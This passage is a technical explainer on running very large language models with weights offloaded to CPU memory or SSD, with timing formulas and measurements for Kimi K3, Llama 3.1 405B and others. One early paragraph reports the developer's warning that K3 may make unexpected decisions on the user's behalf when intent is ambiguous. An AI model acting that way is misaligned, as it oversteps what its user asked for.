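# Running giant language models on small hardware by keeping their weights in CPU memory or on disk: what research it allows

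## What offloading is and why researchers turn to it

Offloading is a way of running a neural network that is too big for the memory of the processor doing the arithmetic. Some or all of the network's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay in the computer's ordinary memory or on its solid-state drive (SSD), and the software reads them from there as needed. This lets one small graphics processor (GPU) or a laptop run a language model with hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, but it can make text generation ten or even several thousand times slower, depending on the hardware.

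A model's weights have to reach a processor every time the model computes anything, and the largest open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) don't fit in the memory of any single GPU. Companies that serve such models to the public spread the weights over many GPUs. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is one of the largest open-weight models. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026), a guide from a GPU cluster provider, suggests planning for at least 2 TB of GPU memory and advises most teams to pay for Moonshot's online service instead, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

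An online service is enough for people who only want a model's answers, but it keeps the model's internal numbers on the provider's machines. A researcher who wants to know which internal computations produced an answer, or how the answer changes when one of them changes, needs the weights on a computer they control. A smaller model is often an acceptable substitute, but some questions are about the large one in particular. For example, Moonshot AI warns of K3's "excessive proactiveness", meaning that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when the user's intent is ambiguous. Moonshot attributes this to training on long, difficult tasks. A model a hundredth of the size, with different training, may not do the same thing for the same reasons.

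### What happens in a forward pass

Kimi K3 is a convenient example because its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the relevant dimensions. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 160,000. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, that passes through 93 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model produces logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses them to choose the next token. One trip from the first layer to the last is called a forward pass.

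A model's weights are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and interpretability research, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, mainly examines these. Activations take up far less space than weights. K3's working vector has 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kB per token at two bytes each, so about 14 MB passes from one layer to the next for a 1,000-token prompt. The weights of an average K3 layer take up about 17 GB. Once a layer has reached the processor, running another prompt through it adds very little to the data that has to move.

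Some recent designs are more complicated than a single vector per token passing from layer to layer. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that carry several parallel vectors per token between layers and mix them along the way. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that layers in K3 draw selectively on the outputs of earlier blocks of layers instead of simply adding everything up. Anyone who records activations from these models has to choose which vectors to record.

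The most important distinction for offloading is between text the model receives and text it writes. When the model reads a prompt (prefill), all the tokens go through each layer together, so the whole prompt takes one weight pass, meaning one reading, from first layer to last, of all the weights the forward pass needs. When the model generates text (decode), every new token needs its own weight pass, because the model cannot start on a token before the previous one exists. Writing a 1,000-token answer therefore takes about a thousand passes, one after another, compared with one pass for reading a 1,000-token prompt.

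During generation, the software stores attention data ("keys" and "values") for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and the number of texts processed together, and it takes up fast memory that could otherwise hold weights. Recent models have much smaller caches. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on attention designs, found from K3's released configuration that 69 of the model's 93 layers keep a fixed-size state and only the other 24 hold data that grows with the text.

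K3 is also a mixture of experts (MoE), as most of the largest open models are. A dense model uses all of its weights for every token. In a mixture of experts, the feed-forward step of a layer holds many alternative blocks, the experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. K3 has 896 experts in a layer and the router picks 16; two further shared experts work on every token. The weights that one token actually uses are the model's active parameters. This design saves arithmetic but no storage, as Yotta Labs points out, since nobody knows in advance which experts the next token will need. (DeepSeek-V4 has a small exception: in its first few layers a fixed rule assigns experts by the identity of the token, so a program could look them up ahead of time.)

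Offloading can leave idle experts on slow storage until the router picks them, so a weight pass that generates one token moves only a few per cent of the model. This saving mostly disappears when the model reads a prompt, because the router sends different tokens to different experts. A weight pass that reads a moderately long prompt moves nearly the whole model. If K3's router chose experts independently and evenly for each token, a 256-token prompt would use about 99% of the experts in each layer.

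### How large the models are

The table lists four current mixtures of experts and, for comparison, one older dense model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024. "Parameters" means the same as weights. The download sizes of the DeepSeek models come from *DeepSeek V4* by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), and that of K3 comes from Yotta Labs. The sizes of Llama and the model by Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, are calculated at two bytes per parameter, the usual 16-bit format.

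| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 865 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 160 GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | about 794 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | about 810 GB |

Some pages give K3's size as 1.42 TiB, which is the same quantity in units of 2⁴⁰ bytes.

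Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much space a model takes up. Qwen3.5 has a quarter of the parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro but is almost as large, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights mostly in 4-bit formats. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization, and it normally changes their values. Both companies applied it during training, so the 4-bit weights are the originals. The easy reduction in size has therefore already been made, and Yotta Labs warns that quantizing K3 below 4 bits typically causes a real loss of quality.

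K3 has 104 billion active parameters, the figure Moonshot AI gives in the model card. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives 50 billion, but that is an estimate from before the weights came out, and the article also lists the active count as undisclosed. The card's dimensions suggest a possible source of the lower figure. With the usual three weight matrices, each K3 expert has about 33 million parameters, so 16 experts in each of 92 layers (one layer is dense) make 49 billion. The other 55 billion are attention weights, shared experts and other parts that every token uses.

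If the always-used part of K3 is stored in 16-bit form, it takes up about 110 GB, and the experts, at a little over 4 bits per weight, take up 1.45 TB. The sum matches the download size. The always-used part, which should ideally stay in fast memory, is therefore too big for any gaming card, though it fits in the CPU memory of a well-equipped workstation.

These models also become outdated quickly. Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that DeepSeek had a new V4 Pro by August 2026, with 1.7 trillion parameters in 893 GB. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, released in November, again has 2.8 trillion. But some newer models are smaller. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents a model with 552 billion parameters, a third of V4-Pro's count. Its base version comes close to V4-Pro's or beats it on several reasoning and coding tests, although it trails on a long-context test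 (45.2 against 51.5). A researcher who needs a certain level of ability rather than a specific model may save more by waiting a few months than by using memory-saving techniques.

### Where the weights can sit

A computer has several levels of memory, and the larger ones are slower. Bandwidth, the number of bytes that can move between two places per second, matters most for offloading. The values below are typical peaks, and real programs reach somewhat less. The values for Apple's chips come from Macinchem's *Running Qwen3.5-397B on a M3 MacBook Pro* (2026).

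| Level | Typical size | Typical bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory, data-centre card | 80–288 GB | 2,000–8,000 GB/s |
| GPU memory, gaming card | 24–32 GB | 1,000–1,800 GB/s |
| Shared memory of an Apple computer | 16–512 GB | 68–819 GB/s |
| CPU memory, desktop computer | 32–256 GB | 60–100 GB/s |
| SSD | 1–8 TB | 3–14 GB/s |

Weights moving from CPU memory to a separate GPU usually cross a PCIe slot, which carries about 32 or 64 GB/s depending on its generation. The slot can be slower than the CPU memory, so some programs leave the weights in that memory and have the CPU do part of the arithmetic. Only the activations, which are small, then cross the slot. Apple's computers do not have this problem because their CPU and GPU share one memory. Their slow step is reading weights from the SSD.

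K3's weights take up 1.56 TB. Reading them all once from an ordinary fast SSD at 7 GB/s takes nearly four minutes. Moving them from CPU memory over a 64 GB/s slot takes about 24 seconds, but few machines have enough CPU memory to hold them. Reading them from GPU memory at 8,000 GB/s would take a fifth of a second. Processors can do a great deal of arithmetic in four minutes, so a run from SSD is normally transfer-bound, meaning that its speed is limited by how fast the weights can be moved. It becomes compute-bound, or limited by arithmetic, only when each layer has a lot of text to process after it arrives.

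### From servers to laptops

The technique is several years old. In 2022 Hugging Face updated its Accelerate library to split a model across GPU, CPU memory and disk, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed team released a tool that streams weights to the GPU layer by layer. FlexGen, a 2023 system by Sheng and colleagues, used offloading to process large batches of text on a single GPU. At the end of that year, "LLM in a flash", a paper from Apple, described how to run models up to twice the size of a device's memory by fetching from flash storage only the weights about to be used. Willison (2026), in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, reported that in March 2026 the developer Dan Woods, working with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, applied Apple's ideas to a mixture of experts, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and ran it on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory at more than 5.5 tokens per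 second. Willison also reported that within days others had run the same model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second, and Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters of which 32 billion are active, on MacBooks with 96 and 128 GB of memory, the larger of which reached about 1.7 tokens per second.

### Two claims to test

For chatting, offloading is almost as easy as the laptop runs made it look, but research is more demanding. The case for using it in research depends on two claims. The first is that offloading keeps the computation exact. The second is that researchers can still study single prompts, though other studies have to use smaller samples.

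Copying a number from an SSD to a GPU does not alter it, so a program that streams the published weights and does the same arithmetic should produce the same logits. Woods's run doesn't test this, because Woods also changed the model. The 5.7 tokens per second came from a version with weights of roughly 2 bits. Macinchem repeated the claim that this version had "production-quality output", but according to the newsletter article *Your SSD Is the New GPU*, it put backslashes where JSON, a common data format, requires quotation marks. A 4-bit version wrote correct JSON at 4.4 tokens per second. The program also used 4 experts per token instead of the 10 in Qwen's design, to stay within what the SSD could deliver. Offloading doesn't require these changes, but people who offload are usually short of bandwidth and so have good reason to make them. Even with unchanged weights, the results may not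 match to the last bit, because processors round, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that DeepSeek wrote special code to make results bitwise reproducible between training and use, which suggests that an exact match can't be taken for granted.

The claim about sample sizes follows from the difference between reading a prompt and writing an answer. A study of one prompt may need only a few passes through the weights, or a few hundred, and a patient researcher can tolerate several minutes per pass. Evaluations that score a model's written answers take much longer, especially with K3, which always reasons before it replies. At 1.7 tokens per second, an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes more than an hour and a half, and generating 200 such answers one at a time takes about two weeks. Sending many prompts through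 each layer while it is in memory lets them share the loading time, but it doesn't reduce the number of sequential passes each long answer needs. If this is right, the length of a study depends mainly on how many times the weights must be read in sequence, and much less on how many prompts it includes.

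## Estimating the running time before starting

A researcher can estimate how long an offloaded run will take before downloading a terabyte of weights. The estimate needs four numbers: the bytes of weights to be moved, the transfer speed, the amount of arithmetic needed to process the text, and the speed at which the processor does it. The result can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that is usually accurate enough for choosing between studies that may take anything from minutes to months.

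### The time of one weight pass

A weight pass spends B / W seconds moving weights, where B is the number of bytes it has to load from slow storage and W is the bandwidth in bytes per second. Weights that stay in GPU memory throughout the run don't count towards B.

For each token, the processor multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. Running N tokens through a model with P active parameters therefore takes about 2PN / F seconds of arithmetic on a processor that sustains F operations per second. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which grow with the square of the text length. For Llama 3.1 405B, they add about 2% to the arithmetic for a 4,000-token prompt and about two thirds for a 128,000-token prompt.

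How the two times combine depends on the program. A simple program copies a layer to the GPU, computes with it, and only then starts copying the next one, so the times add up:

time without overlap = B / W + 2PN / F

A better program copies the next layer while the GPU is still working on the current one. Only the longer of the two times then matters:

time with overlap = max(B / W, 2PN / F)

At best, overlapping copying with computing reduces the running time from the sum of the two times to the longer one. This halves the running time if both take equally long and saves less otherwise. When a model generates a single text, computing takes so little time that overlap makes almost no difference.

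In a dense model every weight is active, so if the whole model is offloaded, B is simply P times the number of bytes per parameter, b. Setting the two times equal gives the number of tokens at which the run changes from transfer-bound to compute-bound:

N = bF / 2W

P cancels out, so the crossover depends on the hardware and the number format but not on the size of the model. Extra tokens in the same pass add almost no time until the crossover, beyond which doubling the tokens doubles the time.

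### An example with Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because it is dense and its configuration is public. This example assumes that all 810 GB of its 16-bit weights are in CPU memory, that they transfer to the GPU at 25 GB/s (a realistic speed for a PCIe 4 slot with a peak of 32 GB/s), and that the GPU sustains 100 TFLOP/s (100 trillion operations per second).

One pass then takes 810 GB / 25 GB/s, or about 32 seconds. Each token needs 810 billion operations, which take 0.0081 seconds, so one pass can process about 4,000 tokens with almost no added time. If the weights come from an SSD at 7 GB/s instead, a pass takes about 116 seconds and can process about 14,000 tokens. The table assumes that computation overlaps with loading the weights.

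| Task | From CPU memory, 25 GB/s | From an SSD, 7 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Read one 1,000-token prompt | 32 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Read four such prompts together | 32 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Read 100 such prompts together | 13.5 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| Write one 1,000-token answer | 9 hours | 32 hours |

With 100 prompts, running from the SSD is no slower than running from CPU memory, because the GPU takes 13.5 minutes to process the 100,000 tokens and even the SSD can deliver the weights in that time. This only works if the program loads each layer once and runs every prompt through it before loading the next, which is called layer-by-layer batching. A program that finishes one prompt before starting another has to load all the weights 100 times, which takes 54 minutes from CPU memory and more than three hours from the SSD.

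The thousand passes needed to write an answer must still run one after another, but each pass can process several answers at once, so ten answers take about the same nine hours as one. Memory for the KV cache limits how many answers can run together. In this model the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so ten texts of 2,000 tokens each need roughly 10 GB.

A bigger GPU doesn't help much here. Each of the 126 layers is about 6.4 GB, and a program that loads one layer while computing another needs room for two. A 24 GB card could perhaps hold another 8 GB of weights permanently, which would shorten the pass by 1%. For a dense model of this size, nearly all the money is better spent on bandwidth and enough CPU memory.

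### Mixtures of experts

For a mixture of experts, B depends on how many different experts the tokens in a pass need. Suppose a layer has E experts and the router picks k of them for each token, evenly and independently. A given token then misses a given expert with probability 1 − k/E, and N tokens all miss it with probability (1 − k/E)^N. The expected share of experts that the pass has to read is

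1 − (1 − k/E)^N

For Kimi K3, k is 16 and E is 896. The estimates in the next table are for a machine that keeps the 110 GB of weights used for every token in CPU memory and the 1.45 TB of experts on an SSD that reads at 7 GB/s.

| Tokens in the pass | Share of experts | Data from the SSD | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 26 GB | 4 seconds |
| 16 | 25% | 363 GB | 52 seconds |
| 64 | 68% | 992 GB | 142 seconds |
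| 256 | 99% | 1,436 GB | 205 seconds |

Generating a token is therefore much faster with K3 than with Llama 405B, even though K3 is seven times as large. Processing a long prompt takes longer, but the time spent reading weights stops growing beyond a few hundred tokens, and the arithmetic takes less time than the reading until the prompt is very long. At 100 TFLOP/s, the arithmetic for K3's 104 billion active parameters takes only 0.002 seconds per token, so about 107,000 tokens can be processed in the time it takes to read the whole model from the SSD once.

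Real routers don't choose experts evenly. In *The Limits of Speculation*, Amankulov and Mamatin (2026) studied a technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and a large model checks them all in one pass. They used Qwen3-Coder-30B as the large model, which picks 8 of 128 experts. Two neighbouring tokens used an average of 12.1 different experts per layer, compared with 15.5 under uniform routing. Ten tokens used 29.0 instead of 61, about as many as four independent tokens would have used. The number of different experts also predicted the time of a pass better than any other single variable, even though all the weights were in GPU memory.

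Kimi models show the same pattern. The developer of WASTE, an engine that runs K3 from an SSD, reported in a discussion on Moonshot AI's model page that processing a 16-token prompt together took 2.35 times fewer expert reads than processing its tokens one by one. Uniform routing would give a factor of only 1.14 for K3. (The developer may have measured this on the smaller Kimi-Linear, for which the uniform figure is still below 1.3.)

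According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot adjusts the router during K3's training, using the distribution of the scores that tokens give to each expert, to prevent very uneven use of the experts. This evens out use over a large and varied body of text, but a single text on one subject can still use some experts more than others. The uniform formula is therefore best treated as an upper estimate that is most accurate for large mixed batches and too pessimistic for one short prompt.

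### Does time follow bandwidth?

If transfer speed limits offloaded runs, slower memory should slow them down in proportion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems* (Wang, Mahar and colleagues, 2024) reports a test that comes close to isolating this effect. The test used the inference program vLLM to serve Llama 3 70B, whose weights take up about 130 GiB, on one 80 GB H100 GPU. Some runs kept the offloaded weights in normal CPU memory, and others kept them in CXL memory, which connects over the same kind of link as a PCIe card. The GPU received 51.68 GiB/s from the CPU memory and 18.39 GiB/s from the CXL memory, a ratio of 2.81. Throughput was about 2.7 times higher with CPU memory, and copying took up more than 99% of the running time.

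The same experiment shows that throughput depends on how many texts share each pass as well as on how long the pass takes. With 70 GiB of weights offloaded to CPU memory, the H100 produced 67 tokens per second. With 90 GiB offloaded it produced 131, although each pass had more to copy (about 1.7 seconds' worth instead of 1.4). Offloading more weights had freed GPU memory for the KV cache, so more texts could share each pass. Dividing the offloaded bytes by the bandwidth suggests that a pass handled about 90 tokens in the 70 GiB run and about 230 in the 90 GiB run. The CXL runs give nearly the same numbers of tokens per pass, as the model predicts, because slower memory makes each pass longer but doesn't change how much work fits into it. At 100 GiB throughput fell to 117 tokens per second, because each pass had more to copy but handled hardly any more tokens.

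Measurements in *ENDOR* (Joo, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) can be used to test the formula without overlap. The team ran OPT-66B, an older dense model from Meta, on a 16 GB RTX 4080 with Hugging Face's Accelerate library. Of the model's 64 layers, 5 were in GPU memory, 8 in CPU memory and 51 on an SSD. A single pass took 54 seconds. Each layer on the SSD took about 1 second. Copying from the SSD to CPU memory took 80% of that time and copying from there to the GPU took 20%, so arithmetic took almost none.

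The layers on the SSD take 51 seconds and those in CPU memory take 1.6 seconds, for an estimated total of 52.6 seconds. This is within 3% of the measured total, but the estimate uses measured copying times. A layer of OPT-66B is about 2.04 GB, so the SSD delivered about 2.5 GB/s and the PCIe slot about 10 GB/s, a third of the peak speed of PCIe 4. An estimate based on that peak speed would have predicted only about a third of the actual time for copying through the slot.

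Joo and colleagues argue that overlapping computation with loading is pointless here because there is so little computation. They are right for a single token, but a program could still save up to a fifth of the time by copying one layer from the SSD while sending the previous one from CPU memory to the GPU.

Copying weights to the GPU while it computes saves time on long prompts. Dborin's *FlashOffload* describes how the company Doubleword changed the inference program SGLang to do this. The test used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose 160 GB of weights didn't fit in the 96 GB of GPU memory on a GH200, an Nvidia chip that joins a CPU and a GPU by a very fast link. SGLang's standard offloading stopped the computation whenever it needed a weight from CPU memory, and took 2.1 seconds to read a 16,384-token prompt. Doubleword's version, which keeps two buffers on the GPU and fills one while the model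 uses the other, took 1.47 seconds.

If the new version completely overlapped copying with other work, copying took about 0.6 seconds and everything else took 1.47 seconds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, so the GPU achieved about 290 TFLOP/s, counting only the arithmetic included in the formula. Nvidia's data sheet lists around 990 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. A researcher who uses the data-sheet number in the formula will expect a compute-bound run to finish in about a third of the time it actually takes.

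During generation, Doubleword could overlap much less data transfer with the GPU's work. The GPU mostly waits for weights from its own memory at this stage, and Dborin puts the bandwidth between CPU and GPU on this machine at about a tenth of the GPU memory's bandwidth. While the GPU reads 60 GB from its own memory, only about 6 GB can arrive from the CPU. Offloading 6 GB can therefore add almost no time, but Dborin expects offloading 45 GB to slow generation dramatically.

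### Two large models on one GH200

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) has the most thorough measurement of the overhead of offloading in ordinary use. Yang and Armour ran two mixture-of-experts models with 8-bit weights on a single GH200, using vLLM with reasoning mode off. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had 68 of its 118 GiB of weights in CPU memory (57%), and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had 344 of 378 GiB (91%). They tested both models on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics).

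The same models could not run on the same chip without offloading, so Yang and Armour fitted a trend to seven smaller configurations that fit in GPU memory, with 3 to 30 billion active parameters. They used it to predict the performance of a model with 10 or 17 billion active parameters. The offloaded runs took 7 to 19 times as long as predicted, had 0.04 to 0.22 times the predicted throughput, and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token. Energy rose less than time because a GPU draws less power while waiting for data. It drew 200–250 W in these runs, compared with 290–700 W for the models that fit. These figures cover only the GPU and its memory. Including the CPU and the memory that held the offloaded weights multiplies the energy by 1.4 to 1.5 for the offloaded runs and by 1.1 to 1.25 for the others.

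Between 14 and 131 texts were in progress at any time. Assuming uniform routing, Yang and Armour estimated that each generation step read 27–97% of the experts and that 180–330 GiB/s crossed the link from CPU to GPU. Wang and colleagues give that link's speed as 419 GB/s (390 GiB/s), so the estimated traffic is 46–85% of the link's speed. Both this and the low power draw are consistent with a run limited by data transfer. However, the traffic wasn't measured directly, and it was lower than estimated if real texts share experts more than uniform routing implies.

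Scores on MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench stayed within 1.2 points of what the same models achieved on a server with eight H100 GPUs, and scores on AIME stayed within 6 points. AIME has only 30 problems, and each model tried each of them four times, so 6 points is about seven answers out of 120, which random sampling alone could easily produce. The result is reassuring for anyone who wants to use offloading for evaluations, though similar scores are much weaker evidence than matching logits.

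These slowdowns come from a machine with an exceptionally fast link. All of the larger model's offloaded weights would cross it in about 0.9 seconds, but would take almost 15 seconds to cross a slot at 25 GB/s. The comparison also uses busy servers that process many texts at once, which is the most efficient way to run a model. In a separate test without offloading on the eight-GPU server, Yang and Armour found that running one text at a time cut throughput to an eleventh and raised the energy per token 6.6-fold on average.

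### Kimi K3 on a laptop

WASTE, a more extreme case, keeps K3's always-used weights in memory, reads each expert from the SSD when the router picks it, and uses spare memory to cache recent experts. It re-encodes the weights, which cuts the expert data needed per token from 26 GB to about 17 GB. On a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory and an SSD that delivered 12.78 GB/s, the developer's first version generated 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second, or about one token every 3 seconds.

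Dividing 17 GB by 12.78 GB/s gives 1.3 seconds, or 1.4 if the unit is really GiB, as the engine's documentation suggests. Reading experts took about 1.6 seconds, or 53.5% of the measured time, so the estimate was reasonably close for that part of the work. The remaining 1.4 seconds were spent on multiplying with the compressed expert weights, on the attention layers and on smaller steps, and in this version very little of that overlapped with the reading. A researcher who took the estimate as the total time would have expected more than twice the real speed.

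The developer has since renamed the engine and made it faster. *WARP* (SQLite Cloud, 2026) reports 0.45 to 0.62 tokens per second on the same type of laptop. The new version reads experts while it computes and predicts which ones the next layer will need. It finds more than a third of the experts it needs in its cache, so reading should take about 0.9 seconds per token. If the other work still takes 1.4 seconds, the formulas give 0.43 tokens per second without overlap and 0.71 with perfect overlap, and the measured range lies between these two estimates.

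*WARP* also separates the time spent on experts from the rest of the running time. K3 normally uses 16 experts per token. Reducing that number changes the model, but it is a good way to test timing. Speed rose from 0.59 tokens per second with 16 experts to 0.70 with 12, 0.89 with 8 and 1.06 with 4. In seconds per token, these points lie close to a straight line, with about 0.06 seconds for each expert per layer and a fixed time of about 0.7 seconds, so this laptop would stay below 1.5 tokens per second even with an infinitely fast SSD.

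Too large a cache can slow generation sharply. Enlarging it from 17 to 23 GB raised the share of experts found in the cache from 36% to 38%, but throughput fell from 0.63 to less than 0.1 tokens per second because the operating system ran short of memory and started moving the cache to disk. Neither formula accounts for this, so the planned cache size should leave some memory free.

On the laptop, the simple estimate is furthest off for reading prompts. Reading all the converted experts once, about 1 TB, should take 80 seconds at 12.78 GB/s. If a prompt needs only one pass through the weights, a machine with a fast GPU should take little longer than that to read 1,000 tokens. But *WARP* reports about 2.8 seconds for each image position, which the language model processes in the same way as a text token. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take 47 minutes.

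One reason is that the engine processes prompts in chunks of at most 64 tokens, according to a code review that a user produced with another AI model, Qwen3.6-27B, and posted on Moonshot AI's page. A 1,000-token prompt needs 16 chunks, and each chunk requires reading up to 68% of the experts, so the reading alone can take almost 15 minutes. The other reason is that the engine does its arithmetic on the CPU, where unpacking and multiplying the compressed weights takes longer than reading them. A slow processor lowers the crossover from many thousands of tokens to a handful. The rule that passes matter more than prompts therefore holds only when the program takes the whole prompt through each layer together and the processor is fast enough to keep up with the reading.

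### How far off the estimates can be

K3 can also run from disk without re-encoding. *Strata*, the documentation of an engine by the developer ro99, reports 38.6 seconds per token for K3 at its published precision, on a workstation with an old Xeon processor, 251 GiB of memory and three consumer GPUs. At 26 GB per token, that is less than 0.7 GB/s. The same machine generated 0.283 tokens per second with GLM-5.2, a 388 GB model, while reading 910 GB from disk over 128 tokens, which is about 2 GB/s. At that rate K3 would take 13 seconds per token, a third of the measured time, and I can't explain the difference from the published numbers.

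Zhang and Feng (2026) measured such errors systematically in *COPE*, though on much smaller models. They ran mixture-of-experts models with 16 to 35 billion parameters on gaming GPUs, processing one text at a time with the experts in CPU memory, and compared nine ways of scheduling the work. Estimates based on peak bandwidth and peak arithmetic speed, like those from the formulas above, differed from the measured time per token by 62–69% on an RTX 4090 and by 47–54% on an RTX 5090. If those errors are mostly underestimates, as the component measurements suggest, the runs took about two to three times as long as predicted.

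Part of the error came from fixed overhead. Moving six experts to the GPU took 2.4 times as long as estimated, because the program also had to prepare the copy and wait until the data was ready. Some operations took time even with no expert to process. Measuring each operation on the actual machine and combining the times with sums and maxima still left errors of 32–41% on the RTX 4090, because operations that run at the same time slow each other down. The error fell to 9–17% only when Zhang and Feng timed short combinations of operations.

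These fixed delays should matter less for the largest models. A PCIe 4 slot can move a 6 MiB expert from one of the small test models in a quarter of a millisecond, while a layer of Llama 405B takes a quarter of a second, so even a small delay is a large part of the total for the small model. Large mixtures of experts fall in between, and the K3 results suggest allowing at least twice the calculated time when generating text from an SSD.

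Measuring the bandwidth is safer than looking it up. Bambini reports in *The WASTE inference engine* that a test of an external SSD, run before downloading K3, showed that the main limit was the enclosure's USB connection, not the drive. *WARP* gives the enclosure's speed as 0.94 GB/s, less than a thirteenth of the internal drive's. Bambini's team then used the external drive only for the original download and put the converted model on the internal one.

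Some programs can also report the number of bytes in advance. *Strata* has a dry-run option that takes about a second and doesn't load any weights. It lists how many bytes will be read from GPU memory, CPU memory and SSD for each part of the model per generated token. It doesn't convert the bytes into seconds, so the user still has to divide by a measured bandwidth.

For a dense model, an even better test is to download only a few layers and time them. The layers are nearly identical, so three layers of Llama 405B, about 19 GB, are enough to predict the time for all 126. The test should use prompts of the intended length and load the layers from the same storage as the real run. The operating system keeps recently read files in spare memory, so repeating the test can make the SSD appear many times faster than it is.

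## Choosing where the weights sit and which program runs them

A program can run offloaded weights in three ways. It can copy each layer to the GPU just before running it, keep the weights in CPU memory and do the multiplication on the CPU, or read from an SSD only the experts that the router picks. The best choice depends on whether a study mostly involves processing prompts or generating text. It also depends on how much researchers need to read or change activations, which is usually hardest in the programs that generate text fastest.

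### Copying each layer to the GPU

The usual program for this is Accelerate, which Hugging Face's Transformers library uses to load large models. Hugging Face's 2025 guide *Handling big models* explains the steps. Accelerate first creates the model without its weights, on the PyTorch library's "meta" device, where an array has a shape but no contents. It then makes a device map, which assigns each part of the model to a GPU, CPU memory or disk. With `device_map="auto"`, it fills the GPUs first, then CPU memory, and leaves the rest on disk as memory-mapped files, which the operating system reads only when the program uses them.

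Functions called hooks, which run automatically before and after a part of the model, move the weights. Before a layer runs, a hook copies the layer's weights to the GPU, first loading them into CPU memory if they are on disk. After the layer finishes, a hook deletes the GPU copy. The rest of the researcher's code can use the model much like any other PyTorch model.

Hugging Face documents several limits of its Accelerate library. It can run an offloaded model but not train it. It copies weights only when a layer needs them, so copying time adds to computing time. When a model spans several GPUs, only one of them works at a time. Accelerate needs at least one GPU, and disk offloading can be very slow without a fast drive such as an NVMe SSD.

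Most of this still holds. In Hugging Face's *Working with large models*, the June 2026 reference for Accelerate 1.14, the offloading functions have no setting for loading weights before they are needed. The hooks leave gradient calculation on by default, although the 2025 guide describes most of the computation as running with it off. A newer option, `strict`, checks that the weight files match the model, but it is off by default. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models* (July 2026), `max_memory={}` now forces the whole model onto disk, but only with a version of Accelerate later than 1.14.

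Each call to the model reads all the offloaded weights again, so it is faster to send many short prompts in one call if their activations fit on the GPU. The automatic map leaves room for the largest offloaded layer but otherwise uses nearly all the available memory, so it is safer to set `max_memory` a few gigabytes lower to leave space for activations and the KV cache.

Accelerate is a poor choice for generating text with a mixture of experts. Transformers typically merges a layer's experts into large arrays while loading, and when Accelerate loads such an array, it copies every expert in it, even if the router picks only 16 of 896. For Kimi K3 on an SSD that reads at 7 GB/s, one new token would take nearly four minutes instead of about 20 seconds. This hardly matters for reading long prompts, which need nearly all the experts anyway. A researcher can check for the problem by timing a one-token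 prompt and a 300-token prompt. If both take equally long, the program is probably loading whole layers.

vLLM, the inference program that Yang and Armour used on the GH200, has two other methods. In the one that vLLM calls zero-copy, the weights stay in CPU memory and the GPU reads them across the link during the calculation. Offloading 10 GB this way makes a 24 GB card behave roughly like a 34 GB card, but it needs a fast link between CPU and GPU. The alternative, prefetching, copies layers into reusable GPU buffers before the model needs them. The user chooses which layers to offload, for example one in every eight, and how many offloaded layers ahead to copy.

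By default, vLLM prefetches one offloaded layer ahead. In its code, the copy of the next offloaded layer starts when the previous offloaded layer finishes. If one layer in eight is offloaded, the copy can overlap with computation of the seven layers in between. If every layer is offloaded, there is no computation to overlap with, so the GPU waits for each copy. Setting vLLM to copy two layers ahead restores the overlap but requires a second buffer.

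This prefetching works only from CPU memory, so the machine needs enough of it to hold all the offloaded weights. According to an automated answer in the forum thread *How to enable expert offloading when using a MoE LLM for inference?*, vLLM can't load only the chosen experts on demand. Zero-copy may come close to on-demand loading in practice, since the GPU should fetch only the weights its calculation uses, but prefetching has to copy a layer before the router has chosen the experts.

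Copying layers to the GPU works well when the machine has one decent GPU and enough CPU memory to hold the model, and there is a lot of input text to process.

### Computing on the CPU

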